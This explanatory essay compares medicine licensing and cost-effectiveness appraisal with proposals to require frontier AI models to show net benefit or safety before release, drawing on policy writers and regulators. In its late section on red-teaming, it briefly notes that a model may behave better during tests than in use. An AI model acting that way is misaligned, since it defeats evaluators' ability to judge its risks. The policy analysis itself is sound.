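# Should General-Purpose AI Models Have to Show Net Benefit over Existing Alternatives, as Medicines Do?

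## How medicines are licensed and then appraised

A new medicine usually has to satisfy two public bodies before a health service pays for it. A regulator decides whether the company may sell the medicine, based on its quality, safety and efficacy. This is called licensing, or marketing authorisation. A second body compares the medicine with the treatments doctors already use, and advises whether the health service should pay for it and sometimes at what price. This comparison is called health technology assessment (HTA), and it also covers devices, tests and services.

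Someone who wants general-purpose AI models to face approval "like medicines" could mean either licensing or health technology assessment (HTA). The phrase covers four questions: whether a product is safe enough, whether it works, whether it does more good than existing alternatives, and whether it is worth its cost. Different bodies answer these questions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) handle licensing. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out HTA for the National Health Service (NHS). In Germany, HTA is the job of the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) and the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), in which doctors, hospitals and insurers decide what statutory health insurance covers.

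| Question | Who answers it | What hangs on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe enough? | FDA; in the EU, the EMA and the European Commission | Whether the company may sell it |
| Does it work? | The same bodies | Whether the company may sell it |
| Does it do more good than the alternatives? | NICE; IQWiG and the G-BA | Funding in England, price in Germany |
| Is it worth its cost? | NICE; in Germany, insurers and the manufacturer in price talks | Funding in England, price in Germany |

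### What a licence requires

*Title 21—Food and Drugs* of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in force. The grounds for refusing approval include inadequate safety tests, results that fail to show the drug is safe, poor manufacturing, a misleading label, and a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect its maker claims. Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled investigations, including trials in patients, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. None of the grounds mentions other drugs. If none applies, the government has to approve the drug, so a company is entitled to a licence for a safe and effective drug even if existing drugs already meet the need.

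Every drug can harm somebody, so a company shows that a drug is safe by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). Licensing is therefore already a test of net benefit, though the drug does not have to beat existing treatments. The FDA does take those treatments into account, tolerating more risk where patients have no other therapy and less where they have many safer ones. In special cases, it also considers harm to people other than the patient. For opioid painkillers, it counts misuse, addiction and overdose among people who never had a prescription.

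Europe works on much the same principle. In *The role of EMA*, Moulon (2014) described the balance of benefit and risk as the main scientific principle of evaluation and said that evaluation excludes economic considerations. The European Medicines Agency carries out the scientific evaluation, which the European Commission uses to decide whether to authorise the medicine. Each member state decides on price and reimbursement.

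A company can choose to test its drug against an existing one. *New Drug Approval* (2010), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists superiority trials among the evidence a company may submit to the FDA. But a placebo trial is often enough, and companies often stop there. *Generating comparative evidence on new drugs and devices before approval*, by Naci, Salcher-Konrad and colleagues, reviewed the drugs that the EMA approved from 2015 to 2018. Each year, only about a quarter to a half had at least one randomised trial against an active treatment. The paper also cites a national survey in which almost three-quarters of American clinicians believed that FDA approval implied a drug was at least comparable to the approved alternatives. Writers on AI policy could easily make the same mistake. Regulators have rarely required a new medicine to improve on existing ones, but for much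 of the twentieth century Norway licensed a new medicine only if the country needed it.

### From licence to payment

EUPATI, a European programme that trains patients to take part in medicines development, distinguishes the regulator's job from that of the health technology assessment (HTA) body. The regulator asks whether a technology does more good than harm for patients with the target condition, and whether it should be on the market. The HTA body asks whether it offers useful benefits compared with what doctors most commonly use, and whether those benefits justify the cost.

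Germany keeps licensing and appraisal furthest apart, because medicines go on sale there before they are appraised. Since 2011 the manufacturer of almost any medicine with a new active ingredient has had to send the G-BA a dossier at launch, with the results of all relevant studies. IQWiG then has three months to report on the drug's advantages and disadvantages compared with the current standard treatment. It looks for added benefit, the improvement a new technology brings over its comparator, which is the existing option assessors judge it against. The manufacturer sets the initial price, and the outcome of the assessment may change it. A drug with no added benefit can legally stay on sale, but its manufacturer has a harder time defending a high price.

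NICE's decisions have greater consequences. When NICE recommends a medicine in a technology appraisal, regulations oblige the NHS to fund it, normally within three months. When NICE rejects a medicine, the medicine keeps its licence and doctors may still prescribe it to patients who pay privately. NICE's manual (2022, last updated in March 2026) also limits appraisals to medicines that have regulatory approval or are expected to have it by the time guidance is published. The two processes still overlap. The UK government's *Introducing new medicines in the NHS in the UK pathway* advises companies to talk to NICE before they apply for a licence, because NICE's process starts first.

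Since January 2025, under a 2021 regulation, national HTA bodies in the European Union have carried out joint clinical assessments of new cancer medicines and of advanced therapies, which are based on genes, cells or engineered tissue. Medicines for rare diseases follow in 2028, and the remaining new medicines in the EU's central licensing procedure in 2030. A joint assessment describes how the medicine performs against the comparators that matter to member states, and how certain the evidence is. It does not judge overall added benefit or cover price. Each country must consider the assessment but draws its own conclusion, and an unfavourable assessment does not block the licence. The United States has no national counterpart to NICE, and public and private insurers there make their own coverage decisions.

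### One appraisal from start to finish

Suppose a company has developed a tablet for a form of heart failure. The drug and its numbers are invented, but the procedure is NICE's. NICE first drafts a scope, which sets out the patients, comparators, outcomes and costs to be considered. It sends the draft to patient groups, professional bodies, the company and the makers of rival drugs, who normally have 28 days to comment. The health department then formally refers the topic to NICE. The committee can later recommend the tablet only for the use that the scope describes, so this appraisal will not settle whether it also helps people with kidney disease.

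During scoping, NICE identifies a wide range of possible comparators, from which the committee later picks the most appropriate. *How we develop technology appraisal guidance* defines a comparator as something the NHS currently uses that the new treatment could replace. It can be a cheap generic, or even a drug with no licence for heart failure if prescribing it is established NHS practice.

The company then submits its evidence, published and unpublished, and NICE pays an independent academic group, such as one at York or Sheffield, to review it. Most submissions centre on an economic model. Trials are short and heart failure lasts for the rest of a patient's life, so the model has to project survival, quality of life and costs beyond the trial data. NICE wants several versions of that projection, including a pessimistic one in which the benefit ends when treatment does. The costs are those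 to the NHS and publicly funded social care. Lost working time does not count, and effects on other public budgets, such as savings from reduced crime after treatment for drug misuse, are counted only by special agreement with the government.

An independent committee meets in public to consider the academics' report and hears from clinicians, patients and NHS managers. If it leans towards refusing the tablet or restricting its use, NICE publishes draft guidance, takes comments for four weeks, and holds a second meeting, usually about two months after the first. The committee can recommend the tablet for everyone the licence covers or only for a subgroup, confine it to research, or reject it. It can also allow managed access, in which the NHS pays from a dedicated fund for up to five years while the company collects the missing data. Managed access is a form of conditional approval, meaning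 permission or funding limited in time or scope while further evidence comes in.

The company and the other formal participants may appeal against the final draft of NICE's guidance. After publication, NICE updates the guidance when new evidence, changed practice or different costs would probably alter the recommendation. It withdraws the guidance if the medicine loses its licence, if its safety comes into doubt, or if the company breaks its commitments on data collection and the breach cannot be remedied.

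### The price of a year of health

NICE uses a common unit, the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), to compare treatments as different as a heart tablet, a cancer drug and a hip replacement. One year in full health counts as 1 and death counts as 0. Patients describe their own health, usually on a standard questionnaire called the EQ-5D, and a representative sample of the British public values states of health in exercises that ask people to choose between them. The analyst multiplies the time a patient spends in each state by the value of that state and adds up the results.

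Say that patients on the existing treatment live four years on average at a quality of 0.6, which makes 2.4 QALYs. On the new tablet they live four and a half years at 0.8, which makes 3.6. The tablet adds 1.2 QALYs. Say also that lifetime care costs £10,000 per patient now and £40,000 with the tablet, an extra £30,000. (A real model would also discount future years, which this one leaves out.) The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs:

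ICER = £30,000 ÷ 1.2 = £25,000 per QALY

Whether £25,000 is a good price depends on what else the money could do. The NHS has a fixed budget, so £30,000 for this patient is £30,000 less for somebody else's physiotherapy, nursing or surgery. The health those other patients lose is the opportunity cost, the benefit given up because money or effort goes to one option and not to another. Subtracting it from the gain gives the net health benefit:

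net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ cost of producing a QALY elsewhere)

For the invented tablet, the answer changes with the last term:

| Cost of producing a QALY elsewhere | QALYs given up elsewhere | Net health benefit per patient |
|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| £25,000 | 1.2 | 0 |
| £35,000 | about 0.86 | about +0.34 |

The trial results and the price are the same in every row. If a QALY elsewhere costs £15,000, the NHS reduces the nation's health each time it pays for the tablet, even though every patient who takes it is better off, whereas at £35,000 it improves the nation's health. For a drug that adds QALYs, the net health benefit is positive exactly when the ICER is below the cost of a QALY elsewhere.

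An ICER can make a treatment that is slightly worse and much cheaper look like poor value even when its net health benefit is positive. If a drug loses 0.1 QALYs and saves £5,000, its ICER is £50,000, which here means that each QALY lost frees £50,000. If a QALY can be gained elsewhere for £25,000, the savings buy 0.2 QALYs for other patients, a net gain of 0.1. NICE asks for net health benefits alongside ICERs partly because of cases like this.

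The cost-effectiveness threshold is the highest cost per QALY that an appraisal body normally accepts. NICE's standard range is £25,000 to £35,000, up from the £20,000 to £30,000 that applied when NICE (2025) announced the change. To reject a medicine below £25,000, a committee has to cite doubts about the model or the estimate. Above £25,000, it looks more closely at how certain the figures are and at benefits that QALYs don't capture, and above £35,000 it needs an increasingly strong case. For the most severe conditions, NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7, so it can recommend a drug whose unweighted net health benefit is negative. For some very rare diseases, the threshold is £100,000.

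In principle, the threshold should equal the opportunity cost. NICE accepts this but says it lacks complete information on the programmes that new drugs displace. Its older range was not based on opportunity cost. According to *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*, the range grew out of NICE's past decisions, and it did not change when researchers later measured what additional NHS spending produces. The £15,000 in the table's first row comes from that research. The UK health department uses this figure in its impact assessments, and Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used it in *Population-health impact of new drugs* to judge two decades of NICE's recommendations. If the opportunity cost is £15,000, the invented tablet, whose ICER is at the bottom of NICE's current range, does more harm than good.

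### The question for AI models

A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use for many different tasks, such as writing software, drafting letters or answering medical questions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or inside the company that built it. Internal use is easy to overlook because a medicine has no effect while it is in the manufacturer's warehouse, whereas a company can use its own model long before it sells access.

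Under a comparative benefit test, a developer could deploy a general-purpose AI model only if its benefits, net of its risks, exceeded those of existing alternatives. The test would combine the comparison made by a health technology assessment body, such as NICE, with a regulator's power to keep a product off the market. A model that failed could not lawfully be used at all, whereas a drug that fails at NICE loses public funding. The FDA, the EMA and NICE do not apply such a rule to medicines. NICE weighs health gains against the cost to a shared budget, but most AI customers spend their own money. The case for a public test of AI models therefore has to rest mainly on risk, particularly the risk of harm to people who never chose to use the model.

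The question is whether the law should forbid a developer from deploying a frontier model until the developer has shown that the model's benefits, net of its risks, exceed those of existing alternatives. The main rival proposal is safety-only approval, under which a developer may deploy a model once it has shown that the model's risks are acceptable, whatever the benefits. Other proposals would require no approval before release.

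## The case for requiring AI models to show net benefit

AI developers do not currently have to prove that their models do any good. In the European Union, the developer of a "high-risk" system must document its accuracy, robustness and data governance before selling it (Fortune, 2026). Accuracy is loosely related to efficacy, but a developer can meet these requirements without showing that the system makes anyone better off. In the United States, the framework for testing frontier models is voluntary and covers cybersecurity risk (Gioino, 2026).

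### What the advocates ask for

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes the fullest complaint about this gap. The institute, a US policy research group, had convened two dozen lawyers, doctors, computer scientists and journalists, who did not always agree, according to its earlier memo, *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*. The 2024 paper argues that AI policy has concentrated on safety and neglected efficacy, meaning whether a product does what it is meant to do. Companies look for danger by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This can expose a hole in a safeguard, but it doesn't show whether the product works. Every AI system could cause some harm, so the institute thinks a regulator has to ask whether the benefits outweigh the harms. In 2024 it thought clear evidence of the benefits was missing.

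The institute wants developers to explain what problem a system addresses and what good it does, and regulators to count benefits to society as well as profit and growth. It takes no position on whether the US needs a new agency. It doubts that FDA-style approval suits general-purpose models, because nobody can list their uses in advance, and thinks the method fits finished applications better. Its standard doesn't require a comparison with existing alternatives, so a system that did more good than harm would meet it even if an older system did the same job equally well.

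Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, wants companies to get approval before deploying any AI system at large scale. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI had benefits but that nobody yet knew whether they would outweigh the risks. A month later, in *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) asked for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" to balance the two. Companies would submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and outside experts could demand more data or further safeguards. Small research releases would need little more than registration. Marcus had described the process to TechCrunch as a trial, a discussion of costs and benefits, another trial, and then a large-scale release once there is confidence that the benefits outweigh the risks.

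Marcus has not always included benefit in the test he proposes. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for details at the hearing, Marcus proposed "a safety review", as Fox News reported in *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* (2023). In *The White House's shambolic AI policy* (June 2026), he wanted the government to consider "the full range of known risks" before a mass release, and did not mention proof of benefit.

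Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wavers in the same way. In *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 podcast debate on The Cognitive Revolution, he wanted companies to quantify harms and benefits, and experts with no money at stake to decide whether the result was "a net positive for the American people". By the end of the same answer, he was asking instead for a demonstration that the harms are small enough to accept. A harmless but useless model would meet the second standard but not the first.

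Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the same institute, comes closest to proposing a comparison with alternatives. *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* credits the FDA with requiring new drugs to be at least as good as the current standard of care, though US law has no such general requirement. Javorsky also suggests that the bar may be too low, since companies choose to make copycat drugs that offer no major advantage rather than take the greater risk of attempting a breakthrough. For AI, however, Javorsky proposes only that developers prove safety.

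Most of these advocates want some proof of benefit, then, and hardly any want proof of superiority. None of them proposes full health technology assessment for frontier models, with a named comparator, a common unit of value and a threshold. A comparative benefit test goes beyond what its best-known allies have asked for, so it needs an argument of its own. Most of the materials are theirs:

1. Deploying a frontier model puts people at risk who have not agreed to it.
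2. Only benefits can justify imposing that risk.
3. The benefits that count are those beyond what existing models and non-AI methods already provide.
4. Developers have reason to overstate those benefits.
5. An independent body should therefore check them before release.

### People who never agreed

A patient who takes a risky drug usually also gets its benefit. The FDA treats harm to people other than the patient as a special case, as it does with opioids, but such harm would be the usual concern with AI. In 2024 GeekWire reported that Gary Marcus had criticized Meta for releasing its models openly, saying its leaders "decided for all of us, and potentially put us at risk."

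AI Now distinguishes the users of a system, such as an employer or a bank, from its subjects, such as a job applicant or a borrower. The subjects often don't know that anyone is using AI on them, and can't opt out if they do. A model can also harm bystanders, who might catch a disease that somebody engineered with its help. Compensation can sometimes stand in for consent, but not when the damage is far more than the developer could pay. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who argued against Tegmark in the podcast debate, conceded that if a reckless release led to a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the lawsuits would bankrupt OpenAI and leave the victims largely uncompensated. Ball accepts that extreme risks call for public policy, but he would rather control laboratories and the companies that make DNA to order than require models to be approved.

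The lack of consent matters for AI models because the possible harm is so large. Cars also endanger people who never agreed to them, yet nobody had to prove the net benefit of the first car. Tegmark argues that learning from accidents worked for cars and fire but fails for a technology where one mistake is too many. If frontier models could not contribute to a disaster of that kind, liability and ordinary product rules would look adequate. And checking the particular hiring system would probably help the job applicant more than checking the model underneath it.

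### Whether a risk needs a benefit

Regulators often accept a risk without weighing the benefits of the particular product. A restaurant inspector, for example, checks the kitchen but does not compare the food with that of the restaurant next door. Tegmark's own example is a nuclear reactor, whose builder must show, he says, that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years. He does not suggest that the builder must also prove that the region needs the electricity.

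A defender of the comparative test can reply that somebody weighed the benefits when setting the limit. Electricity has a known use, so a legislature can decide once how much danger it is worth. A general-purpose model has no settled use, and its abilities change with each release, so a legislature would have no fixed benefit to weigh when limiting its risk. This reply is good when the remaining risk is serious, but making the developer of a harmless model prove its worth to society would restrict people's freedom and protect no one. The premise therefore holds only above some minimum of risk, which Marcus sets roughly by letting small research releases through with a registration.

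### Better than what?

The comparison with existing alternatives is the step that the advocates mostly leave out, and it does the most to decide which models would pass. (Among drug regulators, Norway came nearest to it, with its rule that a new medicine must be needed.)

Suppose a developer releases a new model while its predecessor stays on the market. The release adds only the difference between them: some extra benefit, and some marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Here the baseline is the world with the older model already in it. If benefits and catastrophes can go on one scale, which is itself in dispute, the release is worthwhile when

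added benefit > added probability of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe

Dividing the added benefit by the loss gives the largest increase in the loss's probability that the benefit can justify. The table uses Ball's $100 trillion pandemic as the loss and invented figures for the benefits.

| What the assessor compares the model with | Benefit counted | Highest added risk it could justify |
|---|---|---|
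| No AI at all | $1 trillion | 1 in 100 |
| The developer's previous model | $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| A rival's model of nearly the same quality | $100 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |

So a slightly better model can justify some added risk of catastrophe, but very little. Probably no test could show that the added risk is as low as one in a million. In practice, the developer would have to show that the model's dangerous abilities go no further than those already available, so that the added risk is close to zero. Someone who refuses to accept any chance of catastrophe in exchange for a modest convenience would require the same evidence.

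The assessor also has to measure benefits and risks against the same baseline. A developer who measured benefits against a world without AI, but risks against last year's model, would count the whole trillion dollars of benefit but only the risk added since that model.

The alternatives to a frontier model should include specialised tools. Tegmark names self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, as sources of great benefit that are not particularly risky. If a developer justifies a frontier model by the cures it will help to find, an assessor should ask how many of those cures specialised tools would find on their own. The answer may still favour the frontier model, because no specialised tool offers what Ball imagines from a general one. Ball expects that by roughly 2030 there will be a general system that has largely solved mathematics and compressed a century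 of scientific progress into a decade or less.

Waiting for a safer model is also an alternative. If one with the same abilities will be ready in a year, releasing the riskier model now gains only a year's use of those abilities. Tegmark reasons this way about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. He sees little advantage in having it in three years if developers could build it safely in 20. But a patient who would die before the safer version arrived could benefit only from the earlier one.

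A strict rule that each new model must be better than existing ones would keep out rivals that are no better but could still bring prices down, which would protect whichever company won approval first. Javorsky, who dislikes copycat drugs, also fears that a single AI system will take the whole market. The comparative test can address this if the assessor counts competition as a benefit. A model could also pass by being safer. If it matches its rival's abilities and is harder to misuse, it has the higher net benefit, although releasing it reduces the danger only if people then stop using the rival.

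### What developers claim

Companies that sell AI gain from large promises. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) described technology companies boasting about their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Experts told the outlet that such scores revealed little about which questions a product could reliably answer, or when it could safely replace a human expert. Models have improved enormously since, but a score still needs a proven link to some benefit in use. In medicine, such measures are called surrogate end points. Tumour shrinkage, for example, is quicker to observe than remission, but its value depends on how well it predicts the outcome patients care about.

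Vagueness may make claims about AI's benefits harder to test than exaggeration does. Javorsky complains of promises that AI will cure cancer, eradicate poverty and solve climate change, with few specifics. AI Now observes that the makers of general-purpose systems seldom make claims precise enough to test. The US Federal Trade Commission can already demand evidence for what a company advertises, but it has little to check when a company promises to transform everything.

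Because developers have a motive to exaggerate, their own figures on benefit and risk are weak evidence when nobody else has seen the data, though any particular claim may still be true. Developers can exaggerate risks as well as benefits. Marcus accuses Anthropic of "overselling doom" along with its products.

### Why buyers are not enough

One argument for having a public body judge a model's benefit is that buyers' own checks are much less developed in AI than in medicine, as AI Now finds. Doctors and insurers also screen medicines, and AI Now regards their power to refuse a drug as a second line of defence behind the FDA. Companies that buy AI models do have a reason to judge the benefit themselves, since they pay because they expect to gain and cancel the subscription if they don't. Some buyers judge with care. Altman of Stanford told a Senate committee that Stanford Health Care has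 medical and AI experts weigh a tool's advantages and disadvantages before it goes into use, with a patient and family council taking part.

Even careful buyers mostly weigh their own gains. An employer that uses a model to screen job applications saves staff time, while any bias harms applicants, who had no part in the purchase. Marcus has raised this use, and says outsiders have no real way to find out how common it is. Catastrophic misuse makes buyers' own gains an even poorer guide to overall benefit, since the price one customer pays doesn't include any of the damage from a pandemic that another might start. Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, quotes Marcus's charge that AI companies expect citizens "to absorb all the negative externalities". Economists use "negative externalities" to mean harms to people outside a transaction.

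Some private gains may also be transfers from one person to another. Tech Policy Press' *America Needs Better AI Ambitions* gives the example of customer service, where AI brings efficiencies that please a chief financial officer, but customers probably notice no improvement and staff probably get no more pay. The example is weaker than the article suggests, because savings can reach customers as lower prices, and staff time freed for other work is a real gain to society. But a company's savings figure doesn't show how much of the saving is new value and how much came from staff wages or customers' time.

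Social benefit can also exceed private benefit. People gain without paying the developer when they use a free service or build on a discovery that a scientist made with a model, so revenue understates the model's benefit to society. An assessor would have to count these gains as carefully as the harms.

The objection holds where the buyer bears nearly all the consequences, as with software that tidies one's own letters. If a frontier model only helped people write letters, the public would have no reason to question its customers' judgment. But the same model can also help with a cyberattack, and the letter-writer's satisfaction is no evidence of whether the model's benefits outweigh that harm.

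### Evidence that nobody would otherwise produce

A company that runs a proper trial of its product's benefits pays for all of it and risks an embarrassing result. Its rivals may learn from the trial for free, and a competitor that skips testing gets to market sooner. According to Javorsky, American drug companies before the FDA had no incentive to do costly testing because it put them at a disadvantage. A rule requiring every company to provide good evidence before entering the market removes that disadvantage.

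This argument rests on a historical claim by Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar who took part in AI Now's discussions. As AI Now summarises it, people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Congress required proof of safety in 1938 and proof of efficacy as well in 1962, and the studies companies ran to comply produced a body of knowledge that also helped doctors and later researchers. AI Now sees the same opportunity in AI, where secrecy and the difficulty of explaining a model's behaviour limit what outsiders know.

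Some health products can be sold without proof of benefit. American companies, for example, can sell nutritional supplements without FDA approval if they do not claim to treat a disease. Javorsky puts that market at $40 billion and says many of its sellers hint at benefits they have never had to prove. AI tools in medicine are a closer comparison. Fortune (2024) reported that 97% of the nearly 1,000 AI-enabled devices then cleared by the FDA had come through the 510(k) route, which requires a new device to be "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. The maker can test its software on historical data and does not have to show that patients do better. A study in *Nature Medicine* found no clinical validation data for 43% of the FDA-approved AI devices it examined. Those devices may still be useful, but hospitals have to assume so without clinical evidence.

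Drug companies fit their evidence closely to what the rules require. They prove efficacy, which they must do to get a licence, but often skip the comparison with existing treatments, which is rarely required. If AI developers had to prove only net benefit, we would probably not learn whether most models are better than existing alternatives either. That is a reason to require the comparison from the start.

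The main reason for testing before release is that a regulator has most power over a company while the company is waiting to enter the market. AI Now makes this argument and adds that the FDA's record is much weaker after a product is on the market. In *Dangerous Times*, Kapczynski makes a related criticism of the 21st Century Cures Act, a US law that urges the FDA to approve drugs on less evidence without giving it significant new tools to make companies produce adequate data later. An AI model that fails a test after release may also be impossible to withdraw, because a developer cannot recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

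Marcus's staged trials matter because developers can hardly measure a model's benefits before anyone uses it. A regulator could conditionally approve a limited release, in which some hospitals, schools or software teams use the new model and others keep the old one. The regulator and the developer would agree beforehand on what counts as success, as the FDA and drug companies do when they set a trial's end points. Success is easiest to define for a single use. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, can reasonably ask for proof that therapy chatbots are safe and effective, because psychiatry already has measures of whether patients improve. For a general-purpose model, someone has to choose which uses to test and how much weight to give each one. A limited trial is also much more likely to detect an ordinary benefit than a rare catastrophe.

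An independent body can misjudge a product even when it has the evidence. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether a study supported the effectiveness of Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Of the 11 voting members, seven said no and four were uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June. A congressional investigation found that the agency had worked too closely with the manufacturer, Biogen, and Biogen later withdrew the drug. Javorsky, who cites this case, notes that drug company fees make up about 47% of the FDA's budget and wants any AI regulator to be more independent.

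People outside the FDA could see that the Aduhelm decision was bad because the advisers had voted in public. Much of what the FDA holds on other drugs is confidential, and *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* argues that the agency can and should disclose it. The case for disclosure would also apply to AI. If a regulator kept trial results confidential, developers would still have to run the trials, but buyers, rival companies and the people exposed to the risk would learn only that a model had passed.

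## The case for approving AI models on safety alone

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, called for an approval process for AI like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. Hinton told the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that a company can't put a new drug on the market until it has convinced the FDA, which he estimated takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. He wanted AI to face at least that requirement, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview. Under his proposal, a developer would have to prove to the regulator that its product is safe.

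Hinton had just attended a closed briefing for US senators, where somebody raised the idea of making developers prove safety before release. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), another Chinese account of the interview, reports that he considers AI too valuable to science, medicine and education to stop. So he already accepts that AI as a whole is worth having, and wants each developer to provide evidence about the danger of its own product.

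In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, also compared vetting AI models with the FDA's vetting of drugs.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) develops the idea in more detail. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature to see whether the FDA's methods would suit foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies build products on. It found these models at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk medical devices (Class III), more novel, and potentially just as dangerous. It recommended that regulators approve each foundation model before it goes on the market, with third-party audits, and approve critical or high-risk uses separately. After release, companies would have to report incidents, and regulators could make them restrict, suspend or retire a harmful model.

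The institute notes that a company has to show the FDA efficacy as well as safety. Yet none of the 16 recommendations in its summary would require a developer to show that a model has any benefit. "FDA-style" approval of AI often means testing only for safety, much as the FDA did before Congress added proof of efficacy in 1962.

### Why leave benefit out

Under safety-only approval, a developer has less to prove. It has to address a limited number of dangers, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. To prove benefit as well, it would have to choose among thousands of uses, find out what people would do in each without the model, and measure the difference. The lighter requirements would matter most to small developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the cost of complying with FDA-style rules could reduce the number of developers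 and so help large, established companies.

Leaving benefit out also spares officials from ranking what people ought to find useful. NICE can compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug because both produce health and one budget pays for both. A general-purpose model may write both dialogue for a novelist and payroll software for a company, and no public body has an agreed way to say which is worth more. Officials with the power to refuse a model for having too little benefit could also use that power to block models because they dislike what people do with them.

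Supporters of a benefit test object that buyers mostly weigh their own gains and ignore harm to others. A defender of safety-only approval can agree and give the regulator the sole job of assessing that harm, leaving buyers to judge a model's usefulness, which they know better than any regulator does. This division of labour is sensible as long as the risk that remains after approval is small.

Some people also hold that no benefit can excuse certain risks. A test of net benefit would let a developer impose more danger if it promised more benefit. On the figures used earlier, a benefit of $1 trillion would justify a 1 in 100 chance of a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage. The people who might die in that pandemic never agreed to the risk, and the model might never produce the promised benefit. A fixed limit on risk would block the release however large the promised benefit, and developers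 would no longer have a reason to exaggerate benefits to the regulator.

The two tests would disagree about three kinds of model:

| The model | Safety-only approval | Comparative benefit test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but no better than existing models | Approve | Refuse |
| Above the risk limit, with benefits large enough to outweigh the risk | Refuse | Approve |
| Within the risk limit, but adding some risk and no benefit | Approve | Refuse |

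Safety-only approval is easiest to defend for the harmless model in the first row, since refusing it would protect nobody. People will disagree about the second row depending on whether they think a large enough benefit can justify a severe risk. Safety-only approval looks weakest in the third row, because it exposes the public to a danger without any benefit.

### Testing joined to a veto

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call the FDA's method "approval regulation". The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Many rules include only one of these two steps. For example, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded, made developers report their test results but gave the government no power to stop a release.

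Testing and the veto strengthen each other. A drug company that needs the FDA's permission runs the trials the FDA wants, and more of them than it would by choice. It also has a reason to behave well over many years, because the newest drugs are the most profitable and the same agency will judge the next one. That incentive should be at least as strong in AI, where companies depend on a steady supply of new models.

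Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the rest of the system would carry over so easily. They argue that approval works for medicines because a regulator can identify the product and the firm, measure the risk, and see what companies are testing and developing. They examined whether frontier AI met each of these conditions in 2024.

Unlike a drug, an AI model can change after approval. A customer can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or connect it to software that lets it act in new ways, and either change can make it more dangerous. The regulator would have to decide how much change makes a new product. It would also find evidence harder to pool than it is for drugs. Doctors' reports on thousands of patients can be combined because the patients all took the same molecule, whereas an accident with one customised model may reveal little about another.

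An approval that covers only the public release, as in Hinton's comparison with putting a drug on the market, would come too late for some dangers. Somebody could steal an unreleased AI model, and its developer may already be using it internally. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator should have to approve some earlier steps, such as a large training run.

Regulators know which companies make the leading models, and the high cost of training keeps their number small. But the company that deploys a model is often a different one, with less expertise and no access to the developer's confidential information. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, thousands of companies may deploy it. In medicine, doctors who control prescriptions and courts that hear injury claims limit what happens to a drug after approval. In 2024, AI had only the beginnings of similar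 controls.

Carpenter and Ezell consider the difficulty of estimating the risks perhaps the greatest obstacle to regulating AI models like drugs. Many drugs damage the liver, but regulators can define the damage, test for it, and usually observe enough cases to estimate how often it happens. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. People can describe some possible catastrophes but can't put a probability on them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Others may be events that nobody has thought of. Hinton has said that experts are guessing at the odds of losing control of AI (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). If so, a developer cannot prove that the odds are below a given number.

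Red-teaming helps, but testers mostly look for failures they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis, none of which included a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rule merely because someone can describe an apocalyptic scenario.

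This obstacle makes leaving benefit out somewhat less appealing. A limited trial detects everyday benefits far more easily than rare catastrophes, so a regulator that assesses only safety is left with the harder measurement. But a comparative benefit test is no more workable, because it needs the same estimate of risk as well as an estimate of benefit.

**Testing and development in plain view.** Drug trials are hard to run in secret because the company registers the drug with the FDA, and hospitals, funding agencies and outside statisticians all know about the trial. But companies neglect tests when approval doesn't depend on them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies after approval. Five years later they had completed 26. AI developers can do most of their testing in-house. In 2024 their records of it were patchy,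 and they were reluctant to share them. A regulator could send inspectors, but it would need a lot of them. For comparison, American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

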